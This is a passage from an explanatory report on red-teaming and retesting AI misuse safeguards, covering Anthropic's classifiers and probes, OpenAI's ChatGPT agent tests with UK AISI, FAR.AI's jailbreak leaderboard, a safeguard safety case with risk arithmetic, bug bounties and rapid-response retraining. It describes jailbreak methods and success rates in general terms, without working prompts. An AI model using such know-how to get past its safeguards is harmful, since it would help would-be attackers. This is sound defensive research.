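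Further testing found attacks that succeeded because the two classifiers worked separately, so the output classifier could let through an answer that looked harmful only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both together, but it needed 50% more computing than the pair. They then added a first-stage classifier that used less computing. It screened every conversation and passed only the suspicious ones, about one in ten, to the exchange classifier.

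In the final version, a probe does the screening. A probe is a very small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. The model has already computed this activity to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Red teamers attacked all four systems, again with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

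| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attack queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Computing cost, with the first system as 100 | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

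Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the separate classifiers worked on all eight questions, and these four took an average of 27 hours each to find. One jailbreak against the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and was found after 100 hours. Paid participants found no such jailbreak against the last two systems, although they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final one.

The cost saving is large and well measured. Anthropic puts the final system's cost at about 1% of the cost of running the model. The improvement in robustness is less certain because red teamers found so few high-risk jailbreaks. If the final system were as easy to break as the first, they would have found an average of about 3.7 in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments between rounds, and the four systems did not all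 protect the same model.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, but that is measured from the 0.38% of early 2025. The drop is just under a third when measured from the separate classifiers in the table, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The rate is still very low, and Cunningham and colleagues measured it on a month of real traffic.

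### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. The company treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical advice on risky biology. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see the answer. Automated systems and staff also review accounts and ban people who try to misuse the agent.

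OpenAI tested the layers one at a time. On difficult prompts written by biosafety experts, the trained model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time on its own. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the harmful content in a deliberately hard test set, and 64.7% of what it flagged was harmful. OpenAI accepted the false alarms because it preferred blocking some safe uses to missing dangerous ones.

Several groups then attacked the combined system:

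- Sixteen red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and before release the company either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.
- FAR.AI, an outside testing organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some of the layers. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, so that a failure there could expose everything else. It still found the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.
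- UK AISI found seven universal attacks in four rounds of attack and repair. It began with an older model, o3, and an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of the agent as well.

OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helped people without a biosafety background answer written questions about two biological weapons. Average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one weapon and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none, so a modest effect remains possible.

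OpenAI repaired the weaknesses exploited by all seven of UK AISI's attacks. It wrote in the system card that it would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing. On the day of release, the public record included no UK AISI result for the version with all the repairs.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in September. UK AISI had begun testing in May, so the four rounds before the launch took at most eleven weeks. The two teams met about once a week, and testing continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. By then the institute had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or training its classifiers further. Several of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without any safeguard checking it.

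OpenAI also reported that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and would have set off many alarms. The rounds therefore made such attacks harder but not impossible. The institute's testers had advantages that a criminal wouldn't have, including access to the monitor's private reasoning.

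Even if an attacker would set off alarms, the alarms help only if OpenAI acts on them. The company had to switch off account bans to let UK AISI's testers keep working, so those rounds did not test the bans. Separately, it sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, which flagged every active tester, and its staff banned them all. That is encouraging, but red teamers attack openly and often, so someone who asked a few questions a week from several accounts would be harder to catch.

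### What makes a retest valid

The retest has to cover the configuration that the public will get. The 128 extra tokens at Anthropic and the unchecked routes at OpenAI were both faults in how the companies had connected their safeguards, and perfect classifiers would not have prevented them. Changing the underlying model also matters more than it used to. Anthropic's newest system uses a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, so protecting a different model would require training another probe, and the old attack results would be little evidence of how well the new probe worked.

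The red team should replay the old attacks and add new ones. Replaying attacks shows whether the repair fixed the problems that prompted it. OpenAI's test set for its reasoning model, for example, included jailbreaks that had worked against an earlier version. But a classifier can learn to recognise those jailbreaks and still miss similar ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside 5,681 automated attacks that used methods absent from the classifiers' training. Cunningham and colleagues similarly tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work was not used in training.

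Even held-back attacks become less useful as a test once a developer uses them to make choices. When Cunningham and colleagues combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that did best on the test attacks. The resulting score is slightly inflated, since those weights might not do as well on other attacks. The inflation is probably small, because equal weights did almost as well, and red teamers later ran new attacks on the final system.

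At least some of the testers should have had no part in designing the repair. UK AISI and OpenAI worked closely on specific problems, and OpenAI built custom versions in response to UK AISI's findings. This made the attacks more efficient, but it may also have led both teams to think about the system in similar ways by the fourth round. Newcomers need time to learn a system, but they bring different ideas. The third system in Anthropic's table held up against everyone in the bounty, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks after a lot of effort, using automated tools.

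Testers also need to measure how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests. Otherwise a developer could pass any attack test by making Alder refuse everything, and Anthropic's prototype did refuse many harmless requests. A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for a small group of users. Suppose Alder has a million harmless conversations a day and wrongly refuses 0.05% of them, or 500. If all 500 are among the 10,000 conversations about biology, Alder refuses 5% of harmless biology requests. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder version of this when their revised classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

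The developer should therefore report refusals separately for the field that the safeguards cover. If refusals in that field are too frequent, it can give vetted scientists a less restricted version, as OpenAI planned to do with ChatGPT agent, and keep the strict classifier for everybody else. It can also loosen the classifier for the public, but it would then need to retest.

### Testing until something passes

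Suppose a safeguard is inadequate, but a red team with limited time fails to discover this in 10% of rounds. If the developer repeats the test five times and the rounds are independent, the chance that the safeguard passes at least once is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

After ten rounds, the chance that an inadequate safeguard has passed at least once is about 65%. The figure is the same as in the best-of-N example, but here the extra attempts help the developer get a passing result.

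The length of the test matters just as much. Suppose red teamers need 30 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and have the same chance of finding it in each hour until they do. They would miss it in 10% of tests that lasted 69 hours, but in 51% of tests that lasted 20 hours. A developer in a hurry might give the last retest fewer hours than the first test, which would make the safeguards look better than they are.

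An obvious reply is that the developer repairs the safeguards after each failure, so the fifth round tests a different system from the first. The more the repairs changed, the stronger this reply is.

Suppose that an adequate safeguard would pass a round 90% of the time and an inadequate one 10%, and that the developer initially considers the two equally likely. If the safeguard passes its only round, the chance that it is adequate rises to 90%. Suppose instead that it fails four rounds and passes the fifth, and that the repairs between rounds made no real difference. An adequate safeguard would produce that record with probability 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00009, and an inadequate one with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066. The chance that the safeguard is adequate is then about 0.1%.

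At the other extreme, each repair might effectively produce a new safeguard, with its own 50% chance of being adequate. The earlier failures would then not be evidence about the latest version, and the chance that it is adequate after one pass would again be 90%. The same record of four failures and a pass can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on the repairs.

The reply is strongest when the developer knows why the attack worked and has removed the cause. For example, once a developer closes an unchecked route that let text escape, attacks through that route stop working. Anthropic's exchange classifier likewise corrected a design weakness that had allowed a whole family of attacks. The reply is weakest when the developer has only trained a classifier to recognise the latest jailbreaks. UK AISI's seven attacks on OpenAI's safeguards led to several kinds of repair, so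 the reply is probably stronger for some of them than for others.

A developer can guard against lucky passes by setting the questions, the hours and the standard for passing before each round, and by publishing the failed rounds as well as the successful one. It could also require two passes in a row, with no changes to the safeguard in between. For the inadequate safeguard above, requiring two passes would reduce the chance of passing within five rounds from 41% to about 4%. The second pass would be stronger evidence if a new team ran the test.

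Each round takes time, and a developer may release a model before testers have failed to break its safeguards in any round. The vendor Penligent reports, in a blog post about OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to the launch in July 2026, some within hours, though with much more access to the system than ordinary users have. If testers break the safeguards in the last round before a launch, the developer can still repair what they found, but nobody outside the company can check the repair before release unless the developer delays the launch.

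## From safeguard test results to a threshold for release

If developers could release only models in which testers had found no jailbreaks, they could release almost nothing. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested for them. But a rule that allowed some jailbreaks without setting a limit would let every system pass. Alder's developer needs a measure that improves as the safeguards improve, and a reason to call a particular value good enough.

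### Success rates, hours and dollars

The easiest measure to obtain is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get a harmful answer. Scale AI's *Fortress* uses 500 prompts by experienced red teamers and pairs each with a harmless prompt on a similar subject to catch models that refuse too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a risk score of 13 out of 100 but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 got 74 and refused fewer than 1%.

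A success rate depends on the prompts as well as the model. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the group Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests to 134 models. Just under 2% of responses were usable when the user claimed to be a terrorist planning an atrocity, compared with 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports a "resilience gap", which is how far a system's share of safe answers falls when testers add well-known jailbreaks. The gap separates the effect of the jailbreaks from the effect of the questions. But a system that answers dangerous questions without a jailbreak can also have a gap near zero, so the gap means little unless readers also know the system's score without jailbreaks.

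Low success rates are also less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. For severe risks, testers therefore often measure how many hours of expert time or how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That was a large search, but the total measures OpenAI's effort and doesn't by itself indicate how long an attacker would need to find one.

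### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system that worked across requests for help with biological misuse. The second system took an expert more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required developing a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

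Two systems are too few to show a trend, and the institute found large differences even among recent releases. Some could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours. Protection also varied by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, Davies says that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness.

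The institute later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. A configuration problem then kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's repair. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. The six hours for cyber misuse can't be compared with the seven for biology, so this result doesn't show whether safeguards improved after 2025.

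The time experts need to break safeguards also depends on their skill. Testers learn from each system they break, so if they still need seven hours a year later, the safeguards may well have improved.

### FAR.AI's comparison

In July 2026, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four companies' flagship models on one scale. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and built software to combine them. They tested each model against 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red teamer had put together.

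They tested five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests and then on the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one field.

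| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, by calculation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, by calculation |

The first two costs are total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, not an amount actually spent.

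These totals combine all five fields, but Alder's developer is mainly worried about biology. In that field, the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. The expert-guided attacks found ten on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5.

The automated grader may explain part of that result, which makes "none found in biology" weaker evidence than it appears. People who checked the grader's work found that it had missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% standard. But the misses may not be even, the biology figure comes from only 60 answers, and the ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 show that an attack could pass.

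Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect the comparison between models, which is probably true of the large gap between the top and bottom pairs. But they could measure missed jailbreaks only for Grok 4.3 and Gemini, because the answers they checked from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models included no successful jailbreaks.

The dollar figures also depend on how costs are calculated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5. A calculation in the full report gives $206 because it allows for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that one is reliable. The models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models, but they aren't what a real attacker would pay, because they assume that the attacker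 already has FAR.AI's software.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which take more resources but can work better against strong defences. This may help explain why they found no successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI's testers, who had far more access, broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round that Penligent reports.

Jailbreaks can matter even when they aren't universal. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that covered only a narrow part of cyber misuse.

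### No successes in a thousand attacks

Suppose each random attack on a model has the same chance *p* of being a universal jailbreak. The chance that 1,000 independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. To find the 95% upper limit on *p*, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of attacks. If *p* really were 0.3%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attacks would be

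1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If 1,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could therefore be zero, but it could also be 0.3%, a rate at which another 1,000 attacks would almost certainly include a success. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so at a 0.3% success rate, more than 300,000 of them would work. To bring the upper limit down to 0.01%, the researchers would need about 30,000 attacks without a success.

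The $14,200 is the estimated cost of finding a combination that works at the same limit. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would try about 330 combinations on average before succeeding. A lucky attacker could pay much less, since the chance of success within the first 100 attempts would be about 26%.

The 0.3% limit applies only to random draws from FAR.AI's collection, not to attacks by a person who knows which techniques to combine. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of those the red teamer put together.

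### The example safety case

Hours and dollars measure how hard an attack is, but a developer still has to decide how hard is hard enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, try to answer this by converting the effort into expected harm. They imagine a developer whose model has dangerous capabilities, so that the case for release has to rest on the safeguards. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer's argument goes through these steps:

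1. The developer expresses the highest risk it will accept as a number, such as expected deaths per year.

2. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents each stage of the attack, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need. The people building the safeguards don't see it.

3. Each red teamer tries to get the requests answered, in any order. A grader scores the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The developer then draws a curve for each person, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after each hour of work.

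4. The developer adjusts the curves for account bans. Instead of banning red teamers, it tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their totals. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust for illegal methods that this team can't use.

5. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate *E*(*r*), the total time an attacker would spend evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered.

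6. An "uplift model" turns that time into expected harm, which the developer compares with the limit from step 1.

The uplift model estimates annual risk as

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the harm from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The developer calculates *R* without the assistant, with the unprotected assistant and with the protected one. Only *p*(*t*) changes.

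The safeguard results enter through this equation:

*p*(protected) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unprotected) at time *r*/*Q*.

Here *Q* is the number of requests a novice can make use of per day. With an unprotected model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the novice needs *E*(*r*) extra days to make the same progress. The added risk is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* without it. (The paper's equation for the second of these uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, which appears to be a misprint.)

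### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a novice can use two answers a day from Alder, but must spend a day evading safeguards to get each one, including time lost to bans. Sixty answers then take 30 days of work and 60 days of evasion, so the novice gets only as far in 90 days with the protected Alder as in 30 days with the unprotected version. At the same ratio, 360 days with the protected version are equivalent to 120 with the unprotected one, and 30 days are equivalent to 10.

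| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of success without Alder | With unprotected Alder | With protected Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.4% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 360 days | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.42% | 2.2% | 0.55% |

With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths from each success, the expected number of deaths per year is

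- without Alder: 10 × 1,000 × 0.0042 = 42
- with unprotected Alder: 10 × 1,000 × 0.022 = 220
- with protected Alder: 10 × 1,000 × 0.0055 = 55

Unprotected, Alder adds 178 expected deaths a year. With safeguards it adds 13. If the developer's limit is 20, Alder passes.

The example also shows why the time to find a universal jailbreak can't serve as a release threshold by itself. If the jailbreak keeps working, an attacker has to find it only once. Suppose a novice takes ten times as long as the institute's expert, or about 70 hours. That is roughly nine working days, so a novice with 90 days would still have about 81 days of nearly unprotected use.

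In the worked example, the safeguards reduce the risk so much because every request takes another day. Requests will take that long in practice only if the developer keeps detecting jailbreaks, repairing the gaps and banning accounts. Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer retrains its safeguards on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the red-team test, it also retrains them after every three fulfilled requests, so that a red teamer can't use one jailbreak to get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon.

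### When to repair or restrict a deployed model

The developer can use the same calculation after release, updating *E*(*r*) as the red team and outsiders find new attacks. Suppose a new technique halves the evasion time to half a day per request. Ninety days with Alder are then equivalent to 45 days of unprotected use instead of 30. If the chances of success for the three lengths of attempt rise to 0.1%, 1% and 6%, the average is 0.96%, and Alder adds 54 expected deaths a year. This exceeds the limit of 20, so the developer has to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

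Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to act once an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the limit. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. Novices start their attempts at random times, and those who have already started when the jailbreak appears keep their progress and continue as fast as they would without safeguards. In the paper's illustration, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to take advantage of the jailbreak.

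Alder's developer would have less time. If the added risk climbed steadily from 13 to 178 over six months, it would pass 20 in about eight days. Even if perfect safeguards had kept the added risk at zero at release, it would pass 20 in about three weeks. A one-month deadline would therefore be too long no matter how good the safeguards were at release, because the unprotected model is so dangerous. The developer would need to be able to shut off Alder's help with biology within days.

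The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, which may be optimistic if news of the jailbreak spreads widely. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach doesn't work well when an attacker can cause serious harm within a few days or with only a few requests, because the developer couldn't respond in time, and they leave that problem open.

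### Testing the assumptions

The developer has to guess the number of attackers. With 20 attempts a year instead of ten, Alder would add 26 expected deaths and fail. Doubling the estimated harm from each success would have the same effect. Nobody has good data on either number for an attack that has rarely or never happened.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that a developer can choose pessimistic values for the parameters. They also warn that overly pessimistic evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

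The first reply is fair, because a developer that releases Alder without estimating the number of attackers is still assuming that there are few enough. But a developer with a numerical limit to meet is also tempted to adjust its guesses. If the estimate were 26 with 20 attempts a year, the developer could lower it to 19.5 by assuming 15 attempts, and Alder would pass. The developer should therefore settle these inputs before it sees the red team's results, and whoever reviews the case should see how the estimate changes with other plausible values.

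The model is more reliable for comparing safeguards. In the example, the safeguards remove about 93% of the risk that Alder would otherwise add. That percentage is the same whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand, but it depends on how quickly attackers can evade the safeguards, which the developer estimates from its red team's results.

Red teamers may not resemble real attackers, so Clymer and colleagues try to make them stronger than the novices they represent. The developer hires people with proven skill, pays them for successful attacks and excludes anyone with shares in the company. The red teamers get at least as much information as a novice would have, and may buy jailbreaks on the black market. They can also keep submitting answers until the grader accepts one, while a novice with a wrong answer might lose weeks in the laboratory.

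These measures make it likely that the average red teamer is better than the average novice. But outsiders will outnumber the red team after release, and a novice only has to find a jailbreak that one of them has posted. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue throughout deployment, so their approach gives little support to a developer that tests only once, before release.

The request set can also miss an easier route to the same harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest including requests that are especially easy to get answered or close to legitimate uses. If the red team can't get those answered, it probably can't get the others answered. This argument is reasonable but relies on experts to recognise which requests are easiest.

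The developer also has to decide what "without Alder" means. If novices can already use a competitor's model that is easy to jailbreak, their chance of success without Alder is higher, so Alder adds less risk. Every company could then point to the competitor with the weakest safeguards to justify weaker safeguards of its own. A developer could avoid this by choosing a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does in its capability thresholds, but would then be estimating the risk from AI assistance in general. That risk is larger than the reduction in risk from withholding Alder alone.

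## Retesting safeguards after release

A safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues describe holds only while the developer keeps finding and fixing new jailbreaks. Alder's developer chooses who attacks the safeguards and when before release, but afterward anyone with an account can attack them at any time, and many who succeed have no reason to tell the developer.

### How a developer hears of a jailbreak

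Anthropic pays people to report jailbreaks. In 2024 it was already running an invitation-only bug bounty on its public models. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a continuing programme that pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality and how many questions it works on. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find a jailbreak worth the top payment, they earn $520 an hour. A criminal buyer might pay more, so Anthropic also hires threat intelligence firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for leaked access keys, especially those of customers exempt from the classifiers.

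Someone who finds a jailbreak outside a bug bounty program may have nowhere to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies had no channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2026, found the same problem among frontier developers. They reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

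OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Some secrecy is sensible because a jailbreak published before the repair helps attackers. But a participant whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers alert governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a fix. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is close to this. Anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, though it doesn't pay.

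People who want a weapon won't report their jailbreaks, so the developer also has to monitor use. Anthropic runs classifiers on past conversations, which can be slower and more powerful than those that have to keep up with a live chat. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that got around its regional restrictions and sent refused prompts to more permissive AI models. It banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator came back under new identities.

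### Anthropic's automated attacker

A developer can also search for jailbreaks itself. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had compared a new automated red-teaming system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison covered eight bounty questions and three generations of production classifiers, making 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

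Anthropic aimed to produce, by January 2027, findings more substantial in aggregate than those of its bounties. By its own assessment, it met that goal early. It plans to publish a more detailed account.

The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic scored the attacks, what they cost or whether the system could see the classifiers' scores. Access to the scores could matter a lot, because Anthropic has found that government testers who had it could refine their attacks and target them better. If the system had the scores and the bounty participants didn't, the comparison partly measures the effect of that access. The 24 pairs are also weaker evidence than 24 separate contests would be, because an attack that works on one generation of classifiers may work on the next.

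Anthropic's own report is reasonable evidence that the company has a useful tool, since the claim is specific and a fuller account that contradicted it would be embarrassing, but it is not enough to justify dropping the bounties. The totals don't show whether the system found the same kinds of jailbreak as people did, and missing even one method that people use could leave a serious gap. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues had warned that a developer relying only on synthetic tests could overfit its defences to a limited set of cases, and wanted regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests.

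A machine found stronger attacks on the classifiers in two days than people had found in months. That is mixed news about the classifiers, but the speed is useful for retesting, because a developer can run a two-day test after every major repair, which it can't do with a bounty.

### Triage and temporary restrictions

Someone has to read the reports that come in through each channel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute gave joint advice on this in the institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. The advice covers programmes that pay for reports and those that accept them without payment, according to Professional Security. It draws partly on the institute's experience judging a public red-teaming contest.

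The two agencies broadly welcome such programmes but warn that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advise developers to define clearly what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before opening the programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also point out that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

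Suppose Alder's developer gets 200 reports a month and spends three hours triaging each. That takes 600 hours, or about four full-time jobs. If only five reports describe a serious jailbreak, the developer spends 120 hours on triage for each one, before any repair. A clear scope would reduce useless reports, and reproducible reports would take less time to check.

Anthropic decides how to respond to a jailbreak by considering how widely known it is, how many questions it works on, how capable it leaves the model, what each repair would cost, and how the repair would affect legitimate users. After release, a jailbreak that is already on a public forum needs a faster response than an equally effective one reported privately.

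If a repair will take days, the developer can restrict the model in the meantime. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed adjusting the model's prompt to reinforce the safety rules when a jailbreak couldn't be patched immediately. A developer can also restrict individual users. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited suspicious accounts to older, weaker models. Alder's developer could go further and switch off detailed virology help for everyone except vetted laboratories. That would annoy many students, so it makes sense only for a serious jailbreak and until the repair is ready.

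### Retraining on a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the observation that attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of their release. They proposed that developers put more effort into reacting quickly. Their method has four steps:

1. The developer collects one or more successful examples of a new jailbreak.

2. A language model works out the trick in each example and writes many variants that apply it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this "jailbreak proliferation".

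3. The developer retrains a classifier on the examples, the variants and a set of ordinary requests, then sets the cut-off so that the classifier refuses about as often as before.

4. Testers try new attacks of the same kind, modified attacks and harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues tried five defences on three models against six kinds of attack. The best defence was the retrained classifier. After it had seen one example of each attack, the success rate of similar attacks fell by 99.6% and that of modified ones by 93.6%. One modified attack used Morse code where the training examples had used other codes. The average success rate after retraining was 12% without variants of the attacks, and about 1.3% with 1,000 attempted variants per attack.

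Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that taking the harmless training and test requests from the same collection probably helped. They also assumed that someone had already noticed the jailbreak. Like the safety case, their approach is least useful where a single answer could cause serious harm.

Anthropic later tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its first classifier bounty. It trained the classifier on variants of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a more realistic test, because the later attacks came from people trying new things. But like any replay of old attacks, it doesn't show what people would try against the retrained classifier.

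### How long a repair takes

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. It expected a fix that only changed the classifiers to take one to ten days in many cases, and a fix for a fundamental weakness to take weeks or months. Clymer and colleagues assumed retraining every 24 hours in their safety case, so a developer that needed ten days would have to adjust their risk estimate before using it.

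*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures from the security company Sangfor, some of whose employees helped write the paper. It describes a system that updates Sangfor's classifier against a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. After people confirm that a threat is real, the system generates training data, checks it and retrains the classifier. Over two months, it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without a human taking over. The six threats in the published tests included gambling and misinformation, so the times may not apply to biology, where checking a label can require a virologist.

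Detecting a jailbreak a day sooner helps as much as fixing it a day sooner. Suppose a new universal jailbreak for Alder appears in public every 30 days, and the developer takes two days to notice it and four more to fix it. A working jailbreak is then available on 6 days out of 30, or 20% of the time.

Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks of its protected models to be available on 10–20% of days, or fewer. That is reassuring if a novice needs weeks of back-and-forth advice, as Anthropic thinks likely, but less so if the novice can save up questions, ask them all on a day when a jailbreak is available, and work from the answers for a month.

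### Checking the repair

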